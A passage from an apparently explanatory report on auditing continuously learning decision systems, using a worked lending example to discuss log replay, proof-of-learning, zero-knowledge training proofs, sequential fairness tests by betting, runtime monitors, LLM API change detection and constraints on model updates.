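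In a learning system, a rounding difference can grow. A flagged applicant with an income of 0.7 scores exactly 0.50 with the example lender's starting weights. Suppose the lender's computer approves her and she defaults, which lowers w0 and w2 by 0.05 each. If the auditor's computer puts her score slightly below 0.50, the replayed decision is a refusal and the weights stay the same. From then on, the auditor's weights differ noticeably from the lender's. The auditor can prevent this by applying the logged updates even where the replayed decision differs, and can note the mismatch.

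Parallel processing causes a different problem. Suppose two flagged applicants with an income of 0.8 apply at almost the same moment, and two machines handle them. Both machines read the starting weights, so both applicants score 0.55 and get loans, and both default. An auditor who replays the entries one at a time will calculate that the lender should have refused the second applicant. The log therefore has to record which version of the weights each machine read, as well as the time.

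An auditor may also have reason to doubt the operator's account of which events happened in parallel. In *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2017) study a similar case, in which a server handles many requests at once and its owner may falsify its logs. Their auditor starts with a reliable record of the requests and responses, and uses the untrusted logs to help check whether the right program produced those responses. An auditor of the lender would need a similar record from outside the company, for example from the applicants.

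When outcomes arrive late, replaying the updates requires details that operators may not think to record. Suppose a borrower scored 0.55 in March and repays in September, when the same application would score 0.65. The lender could calculate the error from the old score, which raises w0 by 0.045, or from the new one, which raises it by 0.035. The log has to show which score the lender used. It also has to keep incorrect entries after they are corrected. If the lender recorded a default in May and corrected it to a repayment in June, an auditor needs the false entry to reproduce a decision from late May.

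Privacy law may require the operator to delete some of the history. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include data needed for legal claims. If the borrower who defaulted had their data erased under this right, the auditor could no longer recalculate the update that led to the next applicant's refusal, even if a hash of the deleted entry still protected the rest of the log against tampering.

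Even if the lender deletes everything about the borrower except the weights from before and after her default, those weights reveal her data. Her default lowered w0 by 0.055 and w1 by 0.044, and dividing the second number by the first gives her income, 0.8. The postcode weight changed too, so she had the postcode flag, and the weights fell, so she defaulted. Recovering one person's data is much harder when an update to a large model combines many people's data, but an operator can't assume that such updates are anonymous.

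Some operators may also have to remove what a model learned from the deleted data, which researchers call machine unlearning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say existing methods only partly meet the need to edit models after release. Unlearning is another change to the weights that the log has to record, and an auditor still needs the old weights to explain the decisions made with them.

### Proof-of-learning

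Even when a replay works, repeating every update costs about as much computation as the original training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check only a sample. They wanted to help settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to help developers check work that they had sent to other people's computers. The method has four steps:

1. During training, the trainer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used between one saved version and the next.
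2. The trainer gives this log to a verifier.
3. The verifier chooses some of the saved versions, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the results with the log.
4. If every difference is small enough, the verifier accepts the log.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition for a valid log as

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where θᵢ is one saved set of weights, θᵢ₊₁ is the next, xᵢ is the data used between them, g is the update rule, d is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance. For the default at the start of this example, g gives the weights 0.145, 0.456 and −0.105, and the weights in the lender's log have to be within ε of these.

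Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model, because working backwards from the final weights is no easier than training forwards. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) disputes this and presents attacks that, according to the paper, always produce a fake log that passes verification. It also finds that formally proving the method secure would require solving open problems in learning theory.

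Part of the difficulty is that GPUs introduce small variations, so the verifier has to accept results that differ slightly from the log without accepting false ones. Suppose the tolerance for the example lender were 0.001. An employee could lower the postcode weight by an extra 0.001 at each update, and every step would pass, because the verifier starts each check from the weights in the log. After 50 updates, the extra changes would add up to 0.05, as large as the original postcode penalty.

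Sampling is also better suited to the method's original purpose, checking a claim to have trained a model, than to an audit. If 1 per cent of 10,000 steps are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Someone who falsely claims to have trained a model would probably have to invent many more than 100 steps. But a corrupt employee may need to falsify only one update, just before a friend applies, and the same 300 checks would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it. The example lender's updates are simple enough for an auditor to check them all with almost no tolerance.

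### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems, because the operator proves the whole calculation exactly. The example lender would make cryptographic commitments to the old weights, the borrower's data and the new weights, then prove that the update rule turns the old weights into the new ones. The update involves only a few multiplications, and by 2023 researchers had built practical proofs of training for models such as logistic regression, so the amount of computation should not be a serious obstacle for a small scoring system.

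Training is much harder to prove for larger models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is harder than proving a single answer because training takes a long time, each step depends on the state left by earlier steps, and the process often uses random values. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, reduced the problem by proving only LoRA training, in which most of the model stays fixed. Their proof covers the model's calculations, the calculation of how each adapter weight should change, and the change itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach and combines the proofs of many steps into one.

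| What the operator proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| One step of full training | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| One LoRA step (zkLoRA) | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| One LoRA step (Verifiable Fine-Tuning) | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |

The researchers used different hardware and settings, so these times are not directly comparable. Xia and colleagues estimate that the zkLoRA proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. They also report that proving one step for a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles the layers one at a time.

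Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop checked a proof covering 10,000 steps in about 132 milliseconds. Proving the steps individually, at 17 seconds each, would have taken about two days. At zkLoRA's speeds, it would take between two and four weeks on one GPU. An operator that made a million updates a day would need roughly 1,400 to 2,900 such GPUs to keep up, if they could work on different steps in parallel.

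The proofs work with whole numbers, so the operator first has to round the model's weights and calculations. Two people who repeat the rounded calculation get the same result, which solves the problem of replay. But unless the operator also uses the rounded version to make its decisions, the proof describes a slightly different model from the one that made them.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove a model's test performance rather than its training. The developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test data, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves how well the model did without revealing its weights. The computation required does not depend on the length of the training. The auditor could use the same method to compare the model's errors for two groups of people.

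Proving the main calculations for such a test took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures come from measurements of separate components, not from a complete run. A system with a million updates a day would make about 1,500 of them in 131 seconds, so the proof would apply to a version that was already out of date. It would also not show how the model reached that state, so the woman who complained could not use it to find out why the rule had changed.

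Xia and colleagues describe two other ways to check a calculation. The operator could run it on secure hardware that certifies which program ran. This is fast but requires trust in the manufacturer. Alternatively, several companies could run the same calculation and have a referee settle any disagreement. This works if at least one company is honest and the companies have removed the rounding differences between their machines.

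### Correct updates that do harm

These methods check only whether the operator followed its update rule, not whether following it was a good idea. When the flagged borrower defaulted, the example lender calculated its new weights correctly, but those weights excluded everyone in the marked postcodes. An auditor could use a complete log to explain every refusal that followed, and a zero-knowledge proof of the update would be valid.

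Composer's training had a similar fault, which pushed the model towards invalid tool calls. A proof that the company had carried out each update as written would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the procedure itself.

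## Testing continuously while the system changes

An auditor who waits for a complaint before reading the log may discover a harmful update months after the lender made it. Comparing the two groups' approval rates as the decisions come in would reveal the problem sooner. An ordinary significance test isn't suited to this, because its error rate is guaranteed only if the auditor chooses the sample size beforehand and looks at the result once.

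### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Even if a lender treats two groups equally, the gap between their observed approval rates fluctuates by chance. Each extra look gives the auditor another opportunity to find a gap large enough to appear significant. An auditor who tests at the 5 per cent level at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance rises to about 25 per cent with 20 looks and 37 per cent with 100, and it approaches 100 per cent if the auditor keeps testing indefinitely.

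In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of repeating an ordinary test on successive batches of data. When they used the same error rate for every batch, false alarms rose far above the intended level. They then halved the error rate with each batch, starting at 2.5 per cent for the first and 1.25 per cent for the second. This normally keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent, but the error rate falls to about 0.005 per cent by the tenth batch, which makes the test slow to detect real unfairness.

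### Testing by betting

Their own method is a sequential test, which stays valid however often the auditor looks. The auditor places imaginary bets that the lender favours one group, here called A, over the other, B:

1. The auditor starts with a stake of 1.
2. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, the auditor chooses a number λ between −1 and 1, which sets the size and direction of the bet.
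3. The result d is 1 if the lender approves only A's applicant, −1 if it approves only B's, and 0 if it treats both the same.
4. The auditor multiplies the stake by 1 + λd.
5. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor raises an alarm.

With λ = 0.4, the stake rises from 1 to 1.4 if only A's applicant succeeds in a pair. If only B's applicant succeeds in the next pair, the stake falls to 0.84.

If the groups have equal approval rates, d is as likely to be 1 as −1, so on average each bet leaves the stake unchanged. An auditor who starts with 1 and stops if the stake reaches 20 will therefore finish with no more than 1 on average. That average is also at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20, so the chance is at most 1/20, or 5 per cent, even if the game goes on for ever. This result is called Ville's inequality.

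Now suppose that the lender approves 70 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, and that the decisions are independent. Only A's applicant succeeds in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 per cent of pairs, and only B's in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 per cent. Because the stake grows by multiplication, its typical growth depends on the average change in its logarithm. With λ = 0.4 this is

0.35 × ln 1.4 + 0.15 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.041 per pair.

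The stake has to grow by a factor of 20, and ln 20 is about 3.00, so detection takes roughly 3.00 / 0.041, or 73 pairs. Other bets take longer:

| λ | Average growth of the logarithm | Pairs to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 171 |
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 0.041 | 73 |
| 0.6 | 0.027 | 111 |
| 0.8 | −0.036 | The stake tends to shrink |

These are averages, and individual audits vary widely. With λ = 0.4, about one audit in ten would still be running after 150 pairs. Betting too much is worse than betting too little, since at λ = 0.8 the auditor tends to lose money even when the lender is unfair.

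The auditor doesn't know the gap beforehand, or even which group the lender favours. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with λ = 0 and adjust it after each pair, using only earlier results. A simpler solution is to bet half the stake on each group being the favoured one. The winning half then has to grow by a factor of 40, which takes about 90 pairs.

Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. With its starting weights, and incomes spread evenly from 0 to 1, the example lender approves 40 per cent of unflagged applicants and 30 per cent of flagged ones. Even with the best choice of λ, about 0.22, detecting this gap would take around 273 pairs if the weights stayed fixed, nearly four times as many as for a gap twice the size.

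A regulator may also permit a small gap. To allow for this, Chugg and colleagues subtract the permitted gap from d, play one game in each direction, and raise an alarm when either stake reaches 40. With a permitted gap of 5 percentage points and λ = 0.3, detecting the 20-point gap would take about 157 pairs.

### What an alarm means when the rule changes

Chugg and colleagues test whether the groups' approval rates were equal at every moment while the system was changing. An alarm is evidence that the rates differed at some point since the test began, but it does not show that the present rule is at fault.

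Suppose the lender approves the two groups at rates of 70 and 50 per cent for 60 pairs and then starts treating them equally. By then the stake will typically have reached about 12. It then has up to a 12 in 20 chance of reaching 20 by luck, even though every later rule is fair. The auditor should therefore test the current weights before demanding a correction.

The test can also miss a gap that closes again. Its guarantee of an eventual alarm applies only if, from some point on, the gap stays above a fixed minimum. A long fair period before the gap opens can delay the alarm. If the lender approves 60 per cent of both groups, an auditor who keeps betting with λ = 0.4 will typically have about 0.015 left after 100 pairs. If a 20-point gap opens at that point, detecting it takes about 175 pairs instead of 73. Adjusting λ helps, because the bets stay small while the groups look equal.

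The auditor could start a new test every month, but twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold from 20 to 240 keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, but detection then takes about 133 pairs.

A test can miss opposite gaps if they alternate faster than it can detect either one. A bet on group A with λ = 0.4 gains 0.041 per pair while A leads by 70 to 50 per cent, but loses 0.128 per pair when the rates are reversed. If the lender switched which group it favoured every 40 pairs, bets in either direction would tend to lose, even though the lender never treated the groups equally.

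Slower reversals are easier to catch. When the example lender's postcode weight changed sign after six months, the approval rates for the year were equal. But a sequential test would almost certainly have raised an alarm in the first week, because 1,000 applicants a day, half of them flagged, would have given it 500 pairs a day.

An operator who can see the stake could exploit this weakness. If the stake has reached 18, the operator can cut it to 2.3 by approving only B's applicant in the next four pairs. The auditor should therefore keep the stake and the bets secret while the test is running.

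### Live decisions, test cases and parallel copies

An auditor who uses real decisions doesn't disturb the system and measures what happened to actual people. But an alarm may come from differences in the applicants' incomes rather than from the lender's rule. Pairing applicants with similar incomes reduces this problem, though it leaves many applicants unpaired.

Matched pairs of invented applicants avoid this problem, but on the live lender the result can depend on who applies first, because the first application can alter the weights used to judge the second. Tossing a coin to decide the order prevents this effect from creating a false alarm on average, since each group is equally likely to benefit from the order if the lender ignores the flag both when it decides and when it learns. Randomizing the order does not protect real applicants whose loans depend on weights that the test has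 altered.

A parallel copy avoids this harm. It receives every update that the live lender makes, but learns nothing from the test cases. If incomes have two decimal places, there are only 202 possible applicants, so an auditor could check all of them after each of the lender's 350 daily updates. This would take 70,700 short calculations in total. The auditor would not need betting, because a single mismatched pair would prove that the current weights treat applicants differently depending on the flag. Sequential tests are more useful for systems with too many inputs to check or with decisions that involve chance.

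The auditor also needs evidence that the copy matches the live system. One check is to run a few thousand real applications through both and look for disagreements. For a large model, the operator would have to pay for a second set of machines.

### Refused applicants and harm before detection

Comparing approval rates requires only the decisions and the applicants' groups. Some fairness measures also require outcomes. Equality of opportunity, for example, compares each group's approval rate among applicants who would repay, but nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

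Suppose 100 flagged people apply, the lender approves 30, and 27 of them repay. The lender approved every creditworthy applicant if none of the other 70 would have repaid, but only 27 of 97 creditworthy applicants, or 28 per cent, if all 70 would have. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

If the lender approved a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, each one approved would represent ten such applicants. Chugg and colleagues show how to weight unevenly sampled data without raising the false-alarm rate. The auditor must make smaller bets when using these weights, which slows detection. The method also requires everyone to have some chance of entering the data, so it cannot help if the lender refuses every flagged applicant.

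Outcomes also arrive late. If repayment takes six months to observe, the lender will have made about 64,000 updates by then, and the test results will apply to rules the lender stopped using long ago.

Even when decisions alone are enough to detect a gap, people are harmed while the evidence builds up. Detecting the 20-point gap takes 73 pairs, in which about 15 people from group B are refused loans they would have got at group A's approval rate. For the 10-point gap the number rises to about 27, because the smaller gap takes many more pairs to detect. At 500 pairs a day, continuous testing would detect that gap in about half a day, after those 27 refusals, whereas 4,500 could build up between reviews held every 90 days.

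### Run-time monitors of fairness

A betting test ends with an alarm, but an operator may also want a running estimate of how unequal the decisions are. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that observe a system's decisions and calculate an estimate with an error bound after each event. Each update took less than a millisecond in the paper's experiments, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle for a lender.

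These monitors offer two kinds of error bound. A uniform bound holds at all times simultaneously with the stated confidence, so an operator can watch it continuously. A pointwise bound has that confidence only at each moment taken separately. An operator who watches a pointwise bound and acts when it first looks alarming makes the same mistake as someone who peeks at the results of an ordinary test.

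The monitors rely on the system behaving as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next event depend only on the current state. For the example lender to fit this model, the state would have to include the lender's weights, which an outsider cannot see. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) covers monitors that observe only part of the state, but it assumes that the system has settled into a stable long-run pattern, which a lender that keeps learning may not have done.

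An earlier paper by the same group, *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), aims instead to estimate how fair a system is at the current moment. Using only recent decisions is a simple way to do this, but it makes the estimate less precise. At approval rates of 70 and 50 per cent, the latest 500 decisions per group give the gap to within about 6 percentage points, and the latest 100 to within about 13. For the example lender, even 100 decisions per group would cover nearly five hours and about 70 updates.

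Newer tools make such monitors easier to use. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) designed *FairMon* for high-stakes decisions such as lending and hiring. Users write fairness properties as conditional probabilities, such as the chance of approval given a marked postcode, and watch the values change on a graph. The researchers also connect monitoring with the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

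### Detecting that a model has changed

A customer who uses a model over the internet may want to know whether it is still the model that an auditor tested. Several recent methods check this at low cost by looking for any change in the model's answers, but they don't measure whether the change affects fairness.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect changes to a model by sending it the single letter "x" and asking for one token (a word or part of a word). They compare the probabilities the model assigns to its most likely answers with those from earlier requests, using averages because the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. The method could detect changes as small as one step of further training, but only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, disclosed the probabilities.

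*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using only the model's answers. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two answers are almost tied as the model's first choice, because a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. In the lender example, the flagged applicant who scores exactly 0.50 is the equivalent of a border input.

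*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stability Monitor that sends a fixed set of questions to an LLM endpoint every few hours and compares the answers with an earlier set. The monitor combines the evidence from successive comparisons using e-values, a family of measures that includes the betting stake.

Other methods look for a reseller that charges for one model and supplies a cheaper one:

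- Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask about obscure facts to which the real model gives consistent answers, including consistent mistakes that other models are less likely to share.
- Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose a number, letter or colour, because each model has its own favourites.
- *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses resellers that substitute only some of the answers. It counts answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write, which requires a copy of that model's weights.

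The table gives costs and detection rates. AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher change score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Cost | Result in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly sampling | AUC of 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | 15 requests per check; $2.20 a year if hourly | AUC of 0.90 |
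| Leshin and colleagues | 800 short requests per check | All but one change found at the next check |
| Fang and colleagues | About $0.67 per audit of GPT-6 Astra | 155 of 155 substitutions found; no false alarms in 16 trials |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 requests; $0.003 to $0.048 | Over 99.5% of decisions correct for four models |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 requests; under $0.16, plus computing time | At least 69% detection in 13 of 16 settings with 10% of answers substituted |

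The teams used different models and changes, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Sixteen trials without a false alarm are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a true rate as high as 17 per cent would produce no false alarms in 16 trials about one time in 20. Leshin and colleagues' monitor was slow to find only one change, taking 18 checks to detect a small adjustment to how randomly the model chose its words. In one of its settings, *API-TAIL* almost never detected the substitution.

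Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to monitor 53 commercial services for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. In one case, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model, which the company's public changelog confirmed.

An alarm doesn't show what caused a change. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a model hosted by Parasail, the company explained that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A dishonest reseller may recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Fang and colleagues reduce this risk by generating new questions that resemble ordinary requests, though they don't claim this would work against a reseller who recognised every question.

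A monitor that runs indefinitely will raise some false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. An hourly check with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year, and someone would have to investigate each one.

If a model is supposed to stay fixed, an alarm from a change detector is a good reason to repeat the audit. An alarm is much less useful for a system that learns, because the auditor already knows that the weights are changing. A sensitive detector monitoring Cursor's Tab model, for example, might report a change every two hours. The auditor of a learning system needs to monitor the audited property itself, such as the gap in approval rates.

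### Continuous auditing in practice

Foalem and colleagues explain that internal auditors call ongoing checks of risks and controls "continuous auditing", and managers' checks on their own operations "continuous monitoring". In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) argue that audits of machine-learning systems should be continuous because developers revise these systems quickly and repeatedly.

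The case for sequential testing is strongest when a system makes many decisions in quick succession. A yearly audit can miss or average out changes that a sequential test could catch within days. Sequential testing can also save money when unfairness is severe, because the auditor stops collecting data as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

Cost is a weaker objection to simple checks than it used to be, since some cost a few cents. Broader tests are still expensive. DailyBench, a project that regularly ran standard tests on five commercial models, stopped after 40 days because of the cost, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Staff also have to investigate alarms, and Benbouzid and colleagues note that audits by outside organisations are costly. An operator could run cheap checks continuously and pay for a full audit only after an alarm, but would then miss any problem the cheap checks don't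 measure.

Auditors' dependence on the operator's data is harder to overcome. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish evidence that the operator discloses from evidence that auditors obtain through their own access to the system. Auditors who use disclosed evidence have to rely on the operator to report it accurately. In the example with approval rates of 70 and 50 per cent, only A's applicant succeeds in 35 of every 100 pairs and only B's in 15. An operator that left out 20 of those 35 pairs would make the groups look equal, leaving the sequential test without evidence of a difference. Published commitments to the log and receipts for applicants would make such omissions easier to detect.

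The operator may also never have collected the necessary data. Foalem and colleagues counted 5,733 uses of software tools for responsible machine learning in the projects they studied, and only 118 (2.1 per cent) concerned fairness.

Facchini adds that proposals for continuous auditing usually assume that whoever monitors a system can also change it. A company that buys access to a model can monitor it for unfair decisions, but if the provider won't correct them, the company may have to stop using the model. An outside auditor's warning, too, protects the next applicant only if someone with the authority to pause the system does so.

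## Limiting what updates can change

A monitor can raise an alarm only after a harmful update has taken effect. An operator can instead restrict the update rule so that every update preserves a chosen property. This also gives the auditor less to check. The example lender goes through nearly 128,000 sets of weights in a year but has only one update rule, and a proof about that rule covers every set of weights it produces.

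Kroll and colleagues point out that designers can constrain training so that any decision rule it produces has a stated fairness property, even though nobody writes the rule directly. The operator can then prove that it trained the system this way.

### A limit on the postcode weight

Suppose the example lender starts with a postcode weight, w2, of −0.02 instead of −0.05, and its designer adds one instruction to the update rule. After every update, if w2 is above 0.02, the lender sets it to 0.02, and if it is below −0.02, the lender sets it to −0.02. The postcode flag can then never move a score by more than 0.02. The proof uses induction, which means showing that a property holds at the start and that each step preserves it:

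1. At the start, w2 is −0.02, which is within the range.
2. If w2 is within the range before an update, it is also within the range afterwards, because the new instruction cuts back any value that has left it.
3. Therefore w2 is within the range after the first update, the second, and every later one.
4. Two applicants with the same income and different flags, judged with the same weights, have scores that differ by exactly w2. The difference is therefore never more than 0.02.

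The proof assumes nothing about who applies or who repays, so it holds even if someone feeds the lender false defaults.

The limit makes a large difference when a flagged borrower with an income of 0.8 defaults. Her score was 0.58, so the update lowers w0 to 0.142 and w1 to 0.4536. Without the limit, w2 would fall to −0.078. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gap between the two groups' approval rates would grow from 4 percentage points to about 17. With the limit, w2 stays at −0.02 and the gap grows only to 4.4 points.

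The guarantee covers only changes made through the update rule. An engineer who edits w2 by hand or restores an old backup can break it. The auditor also needs evidence that the lender ran this update rule, which proofs of correct updates can provide.

A neural network usually has no single weight for the flag, because later layers mix it with other inputs. A designer can still guarantee that the flag has no direct effect by running the network twice for each applicant, once with the flag set and once without, and averaging the two scores. Two applicants who differ only in their flag then get the same final score, whatever the weights are. This doubles the computation, and it works only for an input that the designer can identify and switch.

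### Equal scores and equal decisions

A small difference in scores can still change a decision. Start again with w2 at −0.02, and let an unflagged borrower with an income of 0.8 default. His score was 0.60, so w0 falls to 0.14 and w1 to 0.452. The next two applicants have the same income as he did:

| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 0.5016 | Approved |
| Flag | 0.4816 | Refused |

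The scores differ by exactly the permitted 0.02, so the invariant holds, but only one of the two applicants gets a loan. Narrowing the range would make such cases rarer. To rule them out, the designer has to fix w2 at zero, and both applicants must be scored with the same weights, since an update between their applications could lead to different decisions.

The limit on w2 also does not cap the gap in approval rates, because the lender's two income thresholds differ by the size of w2 divided by w1, which grows as w1 shrinks. With w0 at 0.45, w1 at 0.10 and w2 at −0.02, the thresholds would be 0.5 and 0.7, and approval rates would differ by 20 points if incomes are spread evenly. To keep the gap to 5 points, a designer could also require w1 to stay at or above 0.40, because 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05. That calculation assumes evenly spread incomes, whereas the limit on scores needs no assumption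 about the applicants.

Limits also restrict what the lender can learn. If flagged borrowers default more often than others with the same income, w2 cannot fall far enough to reflect it. Their defaults keep lowering w0 and w1 instead, which reduces everyone's scores.

### Other inputs that reveal the postcode

Removing the flag would not remove its correlation with other inputs. Suppose the lender stops recording the flag and starts asking whether applicants rent their homes. If 90 per cent of people in the marked postcodes rent and 10 per cent of people elsewhere do, a weight of −0.05 on renting lowers the average score by 0.045 in the marked postcodes and by 0.005 elsewhere. The difference is 0.04, twice what the limit on w2 allowed.

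Kroll and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring. A system that considers how long people stayed in earlier jobs puts women at a disadvantage if some of them left to have children. They also note that such inputs often carry information that a decision-maker can legitimately use, and deleting all of them would discard it.

Ignoring group membership can make errors worse. In an example Kroll and colleagues take from Cynthia Dwork and others, a social network treats unusual names as a sign of fake profiles. This works for most European names, but in some cultures, including many Native American ones, parents value unique names, so the network would wrongly flag real people from those cultures more often. It could correct this only by considering where a name comes from.

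### Requiring the same answers after an update

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask how an audit could remain accurate if a company, such as a lender, passes it and then switches to a more profitable model. The auditor wants to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates and knows what kind of model the lender uses, but not its weights. After the audit, the lender may adopt any other model of that kind that gives the same answers to the auditor's test applications. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if the true gap stays within a set margin of the auditor's estimate whichever of these models the lender adopts.

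A random sample does not give this protection. Suppose flagged applicants fall into 200 equally common types, and the lender's rule can treat each type differently. If the auditor tests 100 types, the lender can keep its decisions for those and change them for the rest, which can move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

The example lender is much easier to audit if the auditor knows that it uses one income threshold for each group. With the original weights, four test applications are enough, one on each side of each threshold: incomes of 0.59 and 0.60 without the flag, and 0.69 and 0.70 with it. If incomes are spread evenly, any rule with one threshold per group that gives the same four answers has a gap of 9 to 11 points.

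Yan and Zhang's best method chooses each test application to minimise the number still needed in the worst case. It stops when all the rules that fit the answers have nearly the same gap. They prove, under a standard assumption in computer science, that even a rough approximation of this minimum would take too long to compute in general. So they also designed a faster method that uses random choices and needs somewhat more test applications. This faster method repeatedly guesses the lender's rule and picks applications that will either refute the guess or settle the size of the gap.

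Guarding against later changes can take far more data than just estimating the gap. In one example, the lender refuses everyone in one group and can treat each of n types in the other group as it likes. About 16 random applications are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points with 95 per cent confidence, however large n is. A manipulation-proof audit needs a number of applications proportional to n, which means at least 500,000 for a million types.

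These methods are also best developed for approval rates. According to *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), manipulation-proof auditing is still an open problem for some other properties, such as how well a model protects privacy.

### Allowing updates that keep the audited property

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that Yan and Zhang's condition rules out almost any real update. To guarantee the gap, the auditor needs about as many test applications as it would take to reconstruct the model. A company that has to keep all those answers unchanged will very likely end up with essentially the same model.

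In the lender example, when an unflagged borrower with an income of 0.8 repays, the thresholds fall from 0.60 and 0.70 to about 0.49 and 0.58. The gap between them narrows from 10 points to 9.4, which is still within the range that the four test applications guaranteed. But the lender now approves the unflagged applicant with an income of 0.59 and the flagged one with 0.69, so two of its four answers have changed. Yan and Zhang's condition would forbid this update, even though it barely affected the property that the auditor measured.

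Ajarra and Basu instead look for models that keep the property but may differ in every other way. The property they study most is statistical parity, which they define as the absolute difference between two groups' approval rates. The auditor receives a random sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the class of models the owner may switch to, but does not need to know what kind of model the owner uses now.

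They define two goals for such an audit. A class of models is weakly auditable if, given enough data, the auditor can almost always find one model in it whose parity is about as close to the current model's as the class allows. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can find exactly which models in it keep the property.

If each rule in the class sets one income threshold per group, and the audited gap is 10 points, a weak audit might return thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55. A strong audit would return every pair of thresholds 0.10 apart. That includes pairs with the lower threshold for flagged applicants, because an absolute difference does not show which group is favored. An update could therefore reverse which group is disadvantaged and still count as keeping the property. A regulator would have to specify the direction of the gap and decide whether a gap of 10 points was worth keeping.

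To measure how much data an audit needs, Ajarra and Basu adapt the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For straight lines that divide points on a flat surface, it is three, since a line can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways. For their SP dimension, Ajarra and Basu count combinations as the same if they treat the groups in the same way. If two of the three points come from one group, for example, it makes no difference which of those two gets the favourable answer. In this case they count five distinct patterns instead of eight, which gives an SP dimension of log₂ 5, about 2.3.

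Their main results are:

- A class is weakly auditable if its SP dimension is finite, and only then.
- The data needed for a weak audit grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by the square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions.
- Their method needs more data when one group is rare. If only 10 per cent of the sample comes from one group, the upper bound is about 2.8 times as high as with equal numbers.
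- Any finite class is strongly auditable.
- A class with an infinite VC dimension is neither weakly nor strongly auditable, though models used in practice have a finite one.

The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, so Ajarra and Basu conclude that auditing parity requires less information than learning the whole model. The difference may be small in practice, because they also say that both tasks need the same amount of data up to constant factors.

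Finding every acceptable model is generally impractical for an infinite class, so the method instead draws a fixed number of models at random and estimates what share of them keep the property.

Ajarra and Basu tested this on two public datasets. One comes from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether people who have been arrested will offend again, and the other records students' performance. The current model was a logistic regression, and the owner planned to replace it with a small neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated share of acceptable models was within 0.5 percentage points of the true share in all four experiments. They write that the error in estimating parity stayed below their tolerance of 0.5 points, but their table gives 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the student data.

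The method suits a company that announces one planned change. The example lender makes about 350 updates in the day it takes to make 1,000 decisions, so the sample would not describe any single model. Ajarra and Basu leave interactive settings to future work, along with building the audited property into a model's design. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes an interactive audit that avoids reconstructing the model. Each query contains one person from every protected group, and the auditor never sees the model's prediction for any one person alone. This addresses the effort and secrecy of an audit more than the problem of constant updates.

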